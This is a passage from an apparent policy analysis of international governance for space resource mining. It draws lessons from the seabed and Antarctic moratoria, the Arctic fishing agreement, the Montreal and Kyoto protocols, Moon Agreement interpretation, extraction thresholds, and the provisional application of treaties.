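The agreement runs for an initial 16 years, to June 2037, then renews automatically for five years at a time unless a party objects. This is a better approach to ending a freeze than the seabed resolution's. If the science is still poor in 2037, the parties don't have to negotiate an extension. Any party can block renewal, so joining does not commit anyone forever, but this also means that one party can end the agreement when all the others want to keep it.

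No one had fished the area commercially before the agreement took effect, and no one is known to have done so since. Ice covers much of the area for most of the year. States outside the agreement remain free to fish there, but few of them have fleets that could do so. The parties have therefore given up very little so far, and the agreement will face a real test only if valuable stocks move north.

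### Today's calls for a deep-sea pause

The 1994 seabed regime set up the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining beyond national waters and has 171 member states plus the European Union. The Authority has not authorised any mining. According to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), it has issued rules for exploration but not for exploitation, and talks on the exploitation rules will continue into 2027.

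More governments want to make this delay official. In July 2025, Common Dreams reported that 38 states supported a moratorium or precautionary pause. A year later there were 46, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) lists Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of Congo as the latest to join. France, Germany, Brazil, Panama and Fiji were among the states that repeated their support at the Authority's July meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

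These are political positions, and the Authority has not adopted them. Most supporters want the pause to last until more is known, but don't say how much knowledge would be enough. In 2025, France suggested a pause of 10 to 15 years. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition (2026), a campaign group, argues that the law of the sea convention already requires a moratorium, because states must protect the marine environment and mining would damage it permanently. But the same convention created the Authority to organise mining and share the proceeds, which makes that argument harder to defend. According to IISD, other members of the Authority have a strong interest in mining and are unhappy about the delay.

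So far, seabed mining has been paused in practice because the members of the International Seabed Authority have not finished the rules. Such a pause is easy to get around. Under a 1994 agreement on the seabed regime, a member state whose company wants to mine can demand that the Authority complete the rules within two years. If the Authority misses that deadline, it must still consider an application. Nauru used this procedure in 2021 and the deadline passed in 2023, but no company has yet applied to the Authority to mine.

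The greater threat comes from outside the Authority. The United States never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the seabed act that Congress passed in 1980 as a stopgap until a treaty existed is still in force. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that act for mining in international waters, which bypasses the treaty. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition's *Rogue industry actions signal urgent need to strengthen global governance* records that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced an application through its US subsidiary the following week.

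Other companies followed quickly. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the richest known nodule field, companies have obtained or applied for US rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), reprinted from the environmental news service Mongabay, reports that most of these applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing licences for 25 years. Some of the areas overlap with the Authority's contracts, and some with areas it reserves for developing countries. Some also overlap with one another, so US law has not prevented rival claims even among companies applying under it.

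By December 2026 the first American permit for deep-sea mining was close. The US ocean agency had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, and on 30 September conservation groups sued over the lack of public documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expected decisions on its exploration licence and commercial recovery permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

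The Authority's members have responded cautiously. They unanimously backed its exclusive right to regulate the international seabed and discussed asking an international tribunal for an opinion on the legal questions. But Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that in July the Authority's council extended a disputed exploration contract. Greenpeace International identifies the contract holder as a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The company can therefore stay in the international system while it seeks a permit from the United States, and a moratorium is hard to defend if companies face no penalty for breaking with it.

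### Why some held better than others

| Case | Who had to hold back | Expected profit | Agreed end point | Rival legal route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed, 1969–1994 | All states | Uncertain, then low | A future regime, no date | National laws from 1980 | No commercial mining, but industrial states rejected the ban |
| Antarctica, from 1977 | Thirteen governments at first | Low | A future regime, then a ban open to review from 2048 | None that other claimants would respect | No mining in 49 years |
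| Central Arctic, from 2021 | Ten parties | Unknown | 2037, renewed unless a party objects | Only for states outside the treaty | No known commercial fishing |
| Deep-sea pause, 2026 | All states | Disputed | None | US permits | No commercial mining yet, with a US decision due |

Low expected profit cannot explain the differences, because all four cases share it. Deep-sea mining still looks speculative. In November 2026 the United States auctioned two leases in its own waters off American Samoa, outside the Authority's area. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale*, reports that the winning bids totaled $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. That was exactly the minimum price, though the leases do not yet allow mining. None of the four cases shows whether a freeze would hold against an activity that was already highly profitable.

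Whether companies had another legal route to a permit mattered more. In Antarctica, a company could not get a permit that other claimants would honour, and in the Arctic, the likely fishing powers had all joined the treaty. On the seabed, a government that disliked the international rules could offer its companies its own licences. The number of actors matters partly because each additional state that can license mining gives companies another possible way to avoid those rules. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors. The firms are few enough to watch, but their ability to choose between two licensing systems is the bigger problem.

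An agreed end date made the Arctic treaty easier to join, but the Antarctic freeze lasted without one. An end date probably does more to persuade reluctant states to join a moratorium than to keep willing states in it.

Space has some of these advantages. Only five countries have made a soft landing on the Moon: the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan, and profits from space resources are still only forecasts. But several countries, including the United States, already have their own space mining laws, so a space moratorium would start in the position the seabed moratorium reached after eleven years. Their governments could make a moratorium work without a new treaty by refusing companies the authorisation that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires. Each government would want to know that the others were doing the same, because a company refused in one country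 could move to another.

A moratorium would be much harder to maintain during an industrial explosion. A freeze does not need updating as an industry grows, but the gain from breaking it would rise each year. If industry on Earth doubled every year, it would grow about 65,000-fold over 16 years, the length of the Arctic treaty's first term. A government that gave up almost nothing when it signed might by then have many idle machines and a strong reason to leave.

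### Does the Moon Agreement already contain a moratorium?

If Article 11 of the Moon Agreement bans exploitation until a regime exists, the Agreement's parties already have a moratorium and would only need to keep it. The argument for this reading is that the parties must set up the regime when exploitation is about to become feasible, and so before any mining starts. A party that let a company mine first would be using up the common heritage before anyone had agreed how to share it.

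According to Osada, Mexico told the negotiators in 1976 that the wording on feasibility could be read as a moratorium. Some American opponents of the agreement read it the same way. Leigh Ratiner, who represented the L-5 Society, a space settlement campaign group, told the US Senate in 1980 that Article 11 implied a moratorium on exploitation and could cripple investment.

But the drafting history of the Moon Agreement suggests that it imposes no moratorium. India proposed in 1973 that nobody exploit lunar resources except under the future regime, and Iran took a similar position the next year. By 1975 the draft contained a moratorium clause, but in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. Austria's 1978 compromise text left the clause out. When the committee reached consensus in July 1979, the US delegate said that the draft imposed no moratorium, so states could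 begin with experiments and move on to pilot operations.

The text also offers support for this view. Article 11(8) requires all activities involving lunar resources to be compatible with the purposes of the future regime. If the parties could do nothing with the resources until the regime existed, this provision would have little effect before then, though supporters of the moratorium reading can answer that it covers scientific use. In 2008 seven parties jointly stated that international law does not prohibit exploitation, and that the agreement does not rule out any form of it, public or private, that respects the common heritage principle.

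Osada's conclusion that there is no moratorium is the better reading. The failed proposals are weaker evidence than they seem, because delegations may drop a clause for many reasons. The US statement is too, because the US never joined. The 2008 statement is stronger evidence because parties made it. Even without a moratorium, a party that licensed large-scale extraction while refusing to negotiate a regime would breach Article 11(5), though a pilot plant is probably lawful.

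The argument has had little practical effect so far. Osada reports that, as of 2022, the parties to the Moon Agreement had not held a review conference, where they could have taken up the regime. The United States has stayed out of the agreement, and a 2020 order by President Trump also told the Secretary of State to object if any state or organisation treated it as customary law, which could bind states that never signed it.

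### A total ban or a ban above a threshold?

States that want to halt extraction in space would need to write a new moratorium, and no delegation in the current COPUOS talks has asked for one. The main choice would be whether to ban all extraction except for science or only extraction above a certain size.

A total ban is easier to check than a threshold, because any excavator working on more than a scientific scale would breach it, and an orbiting camera might be enough to find one. But a ban would most restrict the states whose agreement matters most, since the United States and China both want to use local materials at their bases. A threshold set above what the first bases need would not restrict their current plans, but it would still bind them later if extraction grew large enough to matter to everyone else.

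A limit by tonnage has to specify whether it applies to the product or to the soil processed. Lunar soil contains helium-3 at concentrations of around ten parts per billion, so a company would have to process about 100,000 tonnes of soil to get one kilogram. A cap of 1,000 tonnes a year on the product would never affect that company, while the same cap on soil processed would limit it to ten grams a year. The difference is much smaller for ice, since 1,000 tonnes of water would take 20,000 tonnes of soil at 5% ice by weight. Soil processed is the better measure if the aim is to protect the ground, and inspectors could check an operator's figures against the size of the pit.

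States would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each company, each state or everyone together. If each company has its own allowance, a large operator can split itself into several companies. A limit for each state avoids this, because Article VI already makes states responsible for their companies, but a firm could gain access to another allowance by finding a new country to license it. A single limit for everyone would prevent both, but it would start a race to use up the allowance.

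Tradable credits are one way to divide a single limit among countries. Osada describes a 1993 proposal by Edwin Paxson, who took the idea from the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Each country would receive credits to mine a certain tonnage in proportion to its population, with extra for the neediest. Countries that could not mine could sell their credits. Critics point out that this favours the most populous countries. On population alone, China and India would together receive about 35% of the credits. The United States would get about 4%, so its consent is hard to imagine.

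A limit by area suits the first likely disputes better, because they will probably concern sites, and it is easier to verify from orbit. Shackleton Crater covers roughly 350 square kilometres, so a limit of ten square kilometres per state would leave room for many operators if the ice is evenly spread. If the good ice is concentrated in one small area, a single operator could take all of it and stay within the limit. The few ridges near the pole that are sunlit most of the time are smaller still. Capping each state's share of each deposit or ridge would work better than a fixed number of square kilometres, but it would require a survey first.

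Either kind of threshold has to be far below the one-eighth limit, so that it takes effect before an operator dominates a site and leaves time for talks. An operator that doubles its output every year takes under seven years to grow from 1% of a limit to the full limit, and only one year to grow from half the limit.

Supporters of space settlement object that governments can stop an industry without banning it. Skran made this argument in *How Not to Mine the Cosmos* (2020), written for the National Space Society, an American group that promotes settlement. The essay was a reply to the Vancouver Recommendations, a set of proposals mainly by Canadian academics. Skran argued that applying planetary protection rules, which guard against biological contamination, to the Moon and asteroids would in essence ban mining there. Requiring companies to collect pristine samples before extraction and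 share them internationally would be "a massive tax", Skran wrote, because each company would have to pay for a science mission and give away what it learned about its own site. Skran also thought mandatory sharing of benefits would scare off investors, as the Moon Agreement had.

Conditions can have this effect. A company with no revenue cannot absorb a cost that an established mine could easily cover, and the Vancouver proposals would apply as soon as mining starts. But the objection is mostly to the timing and size of the burden. Skran was willing to revisit the sampling rule once mining was well established and highly profitable, and to set aside some asteroids and lunar plots for latecomers if everyone interested in mining agreed. A threshold would build that distinction between young and mature industries into the rule. Companies would still worry that governments might lower the threshold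 later, and what happened in Antarctica gives them reason to.

Skran also found a weakness in exemptions for science. A country could place cheap probes on many asteroids, warn others to stay away to avoid disturbing them, and later replace the probes with mining machines. A moratorium that exempted research without limits would make this easier, because only the country that had sent probes would have a lawful reason to be there. The drafters could prevent this by letting anyone take measurements but specifying that placing a probe on a site gives no right to keep others away.

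## Would a framework convention with later protocols suit space resources?

A moratorium keeps sites untouched, but governments still have to write the rules that will end it. A framework convention lets them write those rules in stages, adding binding limits in protocols as they learn more. Governments acted quickly this way to protect the ozone layer, but they achieved much less when they took the same approach to climate change. For space resources, a framework convention would suit rules on notification and damage better than limits on quantity, because a state that leaves ice in the ground may lose it to a rival.

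### The ozone treaties, step by step

By the early 1980s, scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments could not yet agree to restrict CFCs. In March 1985 they adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which set no limits on any chemical. Its parties must cooperate in research, exchange information, and control activities on their territory if these are found to harm the ozone layer. Article 6 creates a conference of the parties, which meets regularly and reviews the science. Under Article 8, the conference may adopt protocols once every party has had the text for six months.

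Two months later, British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments negotiated limits and signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a year before the convention took effect. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. The two stages together took 45 months, less time than the Moon Agreement took to enter into force, even though that agreement contains no numerical limits.

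The original text, which Britain published as the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set modest limits. It froze each party's CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then required cuts of 20% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The parties later tightened these limits several times, and industrial countries had to end nearly all consumption by January 1996, two and a half years before the original deadline for halving it. Every UN member state has since joined, and the parties have phased out almost all the chemicals that damage ozone most.

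### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties change the limits on any chemical already covered without ratifying anything again (Article 2(9)). The secretariat circulates a proposed change, called an adjustment, at least six months before a meeting, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special terms and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN notifies them. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a state that wants to block one knows that the others could outvote it.

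Under the original 1987 voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users more weight. A party that cannot accept a decision may leave on a year's notice, but only after it has been subject to the first limits for four years.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both fast and slow procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. The tighter limits they adopted took effect in just over eight months, on 7 March 1991, according to the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They also adopted an amendment to add new chemicals and create a fund. The amendment needed ratification, so it entered into force only in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. The fast procedure took about eight months again in 1995–96, according to the United Nations'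 *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the limits at least every four years, which gives them a regular occasion to use this power. Expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics inform each reassessment, and each panel has a year to report. Governments therefore learn about available substitutes as well as the damage, and they all receive this evidence before considering a proposal to tighten a limit.

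Trade rules made it costly to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. From 1990 the parties banned CFC imports from states that had not joined, and they later banned exports to those states. They also agreed to refuse new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help outsiders make the chemicals. A state that had not joined could still trade if the parties found that it was obeying the limits. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the effect as a tipping point. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders until they had little choice but to join. The limits also assured chemical companies that they could sell replacements.

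A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years. Even with this delay, India at first refused to join because it planned to expand its CFC industry. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to pay, through a multilateral fund, the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

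Finally, the protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The United States and the European Community each used a little under a third, so the protocol could not have started without at least one of them. Each country could therefore ratify knowing that it would not have to cut back almost alone.

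### Why the climate treaties achieved less

Governments followed the same pattern for the climate. They adopted a framework convention in 1992, with general duties and a conference of the parties, and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It too could take effect only once the countries that had ratified it accounted for a set share of emissions. After the United States declined to ratify, Kyoto could not reach that share without Russia, and it took effect only in 2005. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, whereas Montreal had given them limits that started later. Canada withdrew in 2011, and world emissions kept rising.

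Kyoto also lacked a quick way to change its emission limits. They covered only five years, and setting new ones required an amendment that three-quarters of the parties had to accept. The parties adopted an amendment in December 2012 with limits through 2020, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

The economist Scott Barrett, who has compared the two protocols for many years, attributes Montreal's success to credible sanctions, well-designed enforcement and a clear goal in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009). Montreal also did more than Kyoto to reduce greenhouse gases, because CFCs are themselves powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of one common type warms the planet about as much as 10,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

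Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, estimated that Kyoto's emissions cuts would probably benefit the world more than they cost if countries made them cheaply, but doubted that the treaty would deliver them. Each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefits with everyone. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used game theory to show that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation when nobody can force them to comply. Depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three countries or 200 or more.

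A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a cut costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. No country would cut alone, since it would pay 10 to gain 4. If three countries cut together, each gains 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. This agreement can hold, because if one country left, the other two would gain only 8 each and would stop cutting too. But a fourth country does better by staying out, where it gains 12 without paying, than by joining, where its net gain would be 6. If the benefit were 11 instead of 4, every country would cut even if no one else did.

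For the richest countries, ozone was close to this last case. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the country more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. Sunstein (2011) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that such estimates explain why the United States joined the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. In a reply published with the article, Daniel Magraw objects that the two problems differ too much for this comparison, that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable, and that other considerations may move governments. Magraw is right that the problems differ, but the differences help explain the results. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could expect to sell the replacements. Nearly every industry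 burned fossil fuels, and in 1997 most uses had no cheap substitute.

The same differences made trade sanctions easier for ozone. Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs, but almost all goods take energy to make, so a comparable climate measure would have to cover most of world trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work might be neither credible nor legitimate. Kyoto put all gases and industries into one agreement, which was only as strong as the part that was hardest to enforce. Barrett suggests separate but linked agreements for individual gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it.

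### What a space version would contain

A core treaty for space would need fewer new duties than the ozone convention did, because the Outer Space Treaty already contains many of the necessary duties. The new treaty would mostly have to add procedures for making decisions.

| Article of the core treaty | What it would do | What the Outer Space Treaty already supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Define space resources, extraction and scientific sampling | No definitions |
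| 2. General duties | Require benefit to all countries and regard for other users, and bar ownership of sites | Articles I, II and IX |
| 3. Companies | Make each state authorise and supervise its operators | Article VI |
| 4. Survey and reporting | Start a joint survey of deposits and set deadlines for reports | Article XI, without deadlines |
| 5. Inspection | Let parties visit plants and see production records | Article XII, for visits only |
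| 6. Conference of the parties | Meet every year and adopt protocols and adjustments | None |
| 7. Expert panels | Assess deposits, damage and technology on a fixed schedule | None |
| 8. Disputes | Send a case to arbitration if consultation fails | Article IX, for consultation only |
| 9. Entry into force | Require ratification by most of the states able to extract | None for a new treaty |

States could sign a framework convention before anyone knew how much ice the lunar craters hold, as they signed the Vienna Convention before they knew how badly CFCs harmed the ozone layer. The specific obligations would go into four protocols, which states could negotiate separately.

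**Registration.** Each state would report where its operators intend to work, when they will start and how large an area they need. Under a 1975 convention, states already register the objects they launch, but not work sites. This protocol could come first because it would place little burden on operators and the other three would depend on its data.

**Environmental limits.** A second protocol could set minimum distances between landing pads and other operators' equipment, require impact assessments, and list craters to keep for science. The list could be updated using the procedure in Article 10 of the Vienna Convention, under which a new or amended annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected. Annexes can cover only scientific, technical or administrative matters. This procedure has a weakness for space, since the state that most wants to mine a crater could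 object to protecting it.

The Montreal Protocol's method of limiting quantities does not transfer easily to space resources, because each party's cuts started from what it had used in 1986, and every state's output in space is zero. The parties would have to negotiate absolute amounts or shares of each deposit, and decide how to treat plants that are already planned. Under Montreal, a country could add a factory's output to its 1986 baseline if the factory was under construction or contract by the day of signature and national legislation had provided for it by the start of 1987. A similar clause could protect the first American and Chinese bases. Its cutoff dates would have to fall before serious talks began, or governments would rush to announce plants to claim larger allowances.

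The Montreal Protocol's fund paid developing countries to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, which the donors wanted them to do. Most countries have no space mining to give up, so donors would see a benefit-sharing fund for space resources more as a gift. They would get something useful in return if the fund paid only states that refused to license companies trying to escape the rules. Any country could qualify, because even one without rockets could otherwise set up an office to license those companies.

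The adjustment procedure would matter most for the quantity protocol. With six months' notice before a meeting and eight months from adoption to effect, a new limit would take about fourteen months to bind. If an operator doubled its output every year, its output would grow 2.2-fold in that time, which a cautious limit could allow for. An amendment that took eight years, as Kyoto's did, would take effect after output had grown 256-fold. Assessments every four years would also be too far apart, since output would grow sixteenfold between them.

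Montreal's voting rules would be harder to copy. If votes depended on a country's share of activity, as they partly did in 1987, one state with more than half of all extraction could block any new limit on itself. The later rule, which requires separate majorities in two groups, avoids this. But if one group consisted of the five states that have made soft landings on the Moon, any three of them, with a majority of the other group, could outvote the United States or China. Neither is likely to accept that for an activity it considers important to its security.

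Entry into force raises the same difficulty. The United States accounts for well over two-thirds of world space activity by mass launched, mainly because of SpaceX's communications satellites. If the treaty needed ratification by states that together launch two-thirds of the mass, the United States would have a veto but China would not. Requiring both to ratify would be fairer and would make a limit worth having, but either could then keep the treaty from taking effect.

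### Three existing proposals

The lawyer Dennis O'Brien (2018), in *UNISPACE +50*, proposes building on the Moon Agreement. His model is the 1994 agreement that changed the seabed part of the Law of the Sea Convention after industrial states had refused to accept that part. States would join the Moon Agreement together with an implementation agreement that addressed companies' main objections. An international authority could grant operators priority rights but could not run its own mining enterprise. Companies would supply technology to poorer countries only for fair payment, with an exception for export-controlled technology.

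The authority's structure would also follow the seabed model. All members would sit in an assembly, and a smaller council would have seats for different groups of interests. Both would decide substantive matters by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, but a finance committee would have to agree unanimously on any fees. At first, fees would cover only administrative costs, and members would decide later whether to charge more and share the money. O'Brien admits that this postpones the argument over benefit-sharing.

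The seabed precedent is encouraging up to a point. Britain, Germany and Japan joined the regime after the 1994 changes. O'Brien notes in *Beyond UNISPACE* that the United States almost joined in 2012, until 34 senators said they would vote against the convention. But the Law of the Sea Convention already had 60 ratifications and was about to enter into force when its critics agreed to the changes, so they had to either repair the regime or let it start without them. The Moon Agreement has few parties and has changed little in four decades, so its critics have no similar reason to hurry.

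O'Brien later gave the proposal a broader legal basis. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) contains a ten-article model agreement under the consultation clause in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. States would register all activities with a new agency in the UN space office, file environmental assessments before starting, and own what they removed, subject to their national laws. They would pay no fees on materials used in space, could agree on fees for materials sold commercially, and would review the agreement after ten years. O'Brien argues that this needs no new treaty, which seems doubtful because Article IX requires states to consult but not to agree. If the ten articles created binding duties, many governments would have to treat them as a treaty, whatever they were called.

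The second proposal comes from the Space Generation Advisory Council, a network of students and young professionals. *Effective and Adaptive Governance for a Lunar Ecosystem* (2021) recommends a Lunar Governance Charter that states could make binding or voluntary. The main text would restate the existing principles, require that any use of lunar territory be limited in time and size, and define safety zones, which are areas around a site where operators coordinate to avoid interference. Annexes would list heritage sites, scientific sites and scarce resources. Another annex would contain a protocol on sharing benefits and helping less advanced countries take part. COPUOS would draft updates to the annexes, and the UN General Assembly would adopt them by resolution.

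Adopting updates through General Assembly resolutions would spare states from ratifying each one, but these resolutions do not normally bind states. Updates would be binding only if states had agreed to that in a binding charter. COPUOS also works by consensus, so any member could block an update before it reached the General Assembly. The proposal's less prominent idea about liability may be stronger. If a state ignored the agreed standards and damaged the property of a state that followed them, the charter would treat the first state as at fault. Under existing law, liability for damage in space depends on fault, but nobody has defined the standard of care. A state that ignored a voluntary standard could then have to pay for the damage, even though the standard itself was not binding.

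The most recent of the three, *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes adding a conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty itself and leaving resources for later. Sandler notes that the treaty predates the 1970s, when such conferences became common, and blames the lack of one for how little the treaty has developed. The conference would agree by consensus on what the treaty's vague terms require. International law allows parties to interpret a treaty through later agreements, which do not need ratification. The conference would start with subjects on which states largely agree, such as debris, supervision of companies and notification. It would turn to mining and safety zones once the same officials had worked together for some years.

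Sandler's draft article would not allow a quantity limit, however. It bars the conference from adding to states' rights and obligations, so members could agree that "due regard" means 60 days' notice before a landing, but they could hardly interpret it to include a tonnage cap. Creating the conference would also require an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty. A majority of the parties, roughly 60 states, would have to accept the amendment. Sandler calls other treaty amendments politically unrealistic. This one would require less of states, but it is not clear that it would be much easier to adopt.

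Sandler acknowledges that any participant in the conference could block a decision, including states with no space programme, and that major powers might withdraw or negotiate in other forums. Sandler replies that space needs "rules of the road", whereas climate policy needs governments to rebuild their energy systems at great cost. The climate conferences have produced a large body of shared procedures since 1992, even as emissions rose. This is a good argument for agreeing on notification and safe distances, but not for agreeing on quantity limits, which would require governments to give up something valuable, as emission cuts do.

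### A harm to prevent or a prize to divide?

The main objection to using the ozone treaties as a model is that ice in a lunar crater belongs to whoever digs it up first, so a country that takes less leaves more for its competitors, including those that have refused to sign. With CFCs, a cut by one country protected all the others, because every country loses if the ozone layer thins.

Suppose a crater holds 100 units of ice and, without a protocol, four states would take 25 each. If three of them sign a protocol and limit themselves to 10 each, the fourth can take 70. If the limit is 5 each, it can take 85. A stricter protocol therefore gives the fourth state a stronger reason to stay out, unless the members can make its ice hard to use or sell. The Montreal Protocol had the opposite effect, because the market open to states outside the treaty shrank as more states joined.

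Members of a space protocol could try to recreate that pressure by refusing to buy material from outsiders, launch their equipment, insure their missions or let them use ground stations. This could work against a small company whose only likely customer is NASA. It would have little effect on China or the United States, since each has its own rockets and could use the ice at its own base. An industrial explosion would weaken the pressure further, because an operator whose machines built most of their own parts would need fewer suppliers and customers.

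Whaling is a closer precedent for dividing a valuable resource, and a discouraging one, because the states that most wanted to catch whales could escape the limits. Under a 1946 convention, a commission can change catch limits quickly, by a three-quarters majority, but a state that objects within 90 days is not bound. For years the commission set a single limit for the Antarctic without national shares, so fleets raced to fill it. When the commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it still hunts whales today. Japan left the convention in 2019.

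The objection applies less to landing distances and registration, where the ozone model fits well. When Apollo 12 landed in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted an old American probe about 160 metres away. With no air to slow it, dust from a landing can travel for kilometres, so every operator with equipment near the pole is exposed to everyone else's landings. Each would gain from a rule on distances if the others followed it, and none would gain much by breaking it, since its own machines would be at risk when the others stopped complying. A state would also gain little by avoiding registration, because hiding the location of its plant makes it more likely that someone will land too close.

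Ozone policy also involved dividing something valuable. The 1986 baseline gave the biggest users the biggest allowances, and companies with good substitutes expected to profit when competitors had to stop selling CFCs. Substitutes could also ease competition for sites on the Moon. An operator can extract oxygen from ordinary regolith, though this takes more energy, and can get power from a nuclear reactor instead of a sunlit ridge. If these alternatives become cheap, the best sites will matter less and states will give them up more easily. Expert panels could track the alternatives, much as the Montreal Protocol's panels tracked replacements for CFCs.

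A quantity limit might still hold because so few states can mine. Under Barrett's theory, small groups are more likely to sustain an agreement, and for the next decade the group may include little more than the United States and China. Each could respond to a breach by exceeding its own limit, which gives both a reason to comply even without sanctions. But this works only if the other state can still catch up. If output doubled every year, a state that broke the limit for a few years without a response would be so far ahead that its rival's threat to mine more would no longer deter it.

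## Can a treaty bind states before it enters into force?

A framework convention does not normally bind states until it enters into force, which took four and a half years for the Moon Agreement. States can avoid the wait through provisional application, which makes all or part of a treaty binding from signature or another agreed date. The United States, Russia and China all provisionally applied the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining. But states can usually leave a provisionally applied treaty quickly, and some constitutions do not allow provisional application. For space resources, it would work well for notification and registration rules, but it would work for a limit on the quantity extracted only if the main mining states began applying the limit together.

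### What Article 25 allows

Under Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty or part of one applies provisionally until it enters into force if the text provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed otherwise. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

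Article 25 leaves many questions open, including what legal effect provisional application has. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed these questions in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021). The Guide is not binding, and the UN General Assembly (2021) only took note of it, but most of it describes existing law.

According to the Guide, a state that applies a treaty provisionally has a legal obligation to carry it out in good faith, and is internationally responsible if it does not. The obligation can start on signature, on a set date, on notification or when an international organisation decides. If the treaty has no clause on provisional application, states can agree to it through a separate treaty or a conference resolution. A single state can also make a declaration, if the others expressly accept it. Syria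 declared in 2013 that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. The convention does not provide for this, but no party objected.

Provisional application is weaker than entry into force, mainly because it is easier to end. The Commission decided against adding a standard notice period, so a state may be able to stop as soon as the others receive its notice. Stopping does not cancel obligations that arose earlier. If one state commits a serious breach, another may stop applying the treaty to that state alone. Suspending the treaty in this way works for exchanging landing notices but not for a cap on lunar ice, because any extra ice a state takes in response leaves less for everyone.

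### Why Article 18 is not enough

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) examines how this duty relates to provisional application, since both cover the period before entry into force.

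Suppose a treaty requires 60 days' notice of a landing and lets each state process 100,000 tonnes of lunar soil a year. A signatory that lands unannounced or processes 110,000 tonnes is in breach if the treaty applies provisionally, but probably not if only Article 18 binds it, because the treaty could still work once it entered into force. Stripping the only good deposit might violate Article 18, because there would be nothing left to limit. But a government could free itself from its Article 18 duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

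### Forty-seven years of provisional trade rules

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was the main set of world trade rules for nearly half a century, and governments applied it provisionally throughout. Eight governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply it from 1 January 1948, two months after the date of their protocol. None of them had to start unless all eight signed the protocol by 15 November 1947. They expected a new International Trade Organization to take over soon, but its charter never entered into force. The World Trade Organization replaced the arrangement in 1995.

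The eight governments could move quickly because they did not have to change their laws first. They applied the tariff cuts in full, but many of the other rules only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". The WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* records that members later narrowed this exception to laws that left the executive no choice, so a minister with discretion had to use it to comply with the agreement. Brazil could keep taxes that discriminated against imports because only its congress could change them. In the 1950s, about half of the 13 governments that answered an inquiry reported laws of this kind.

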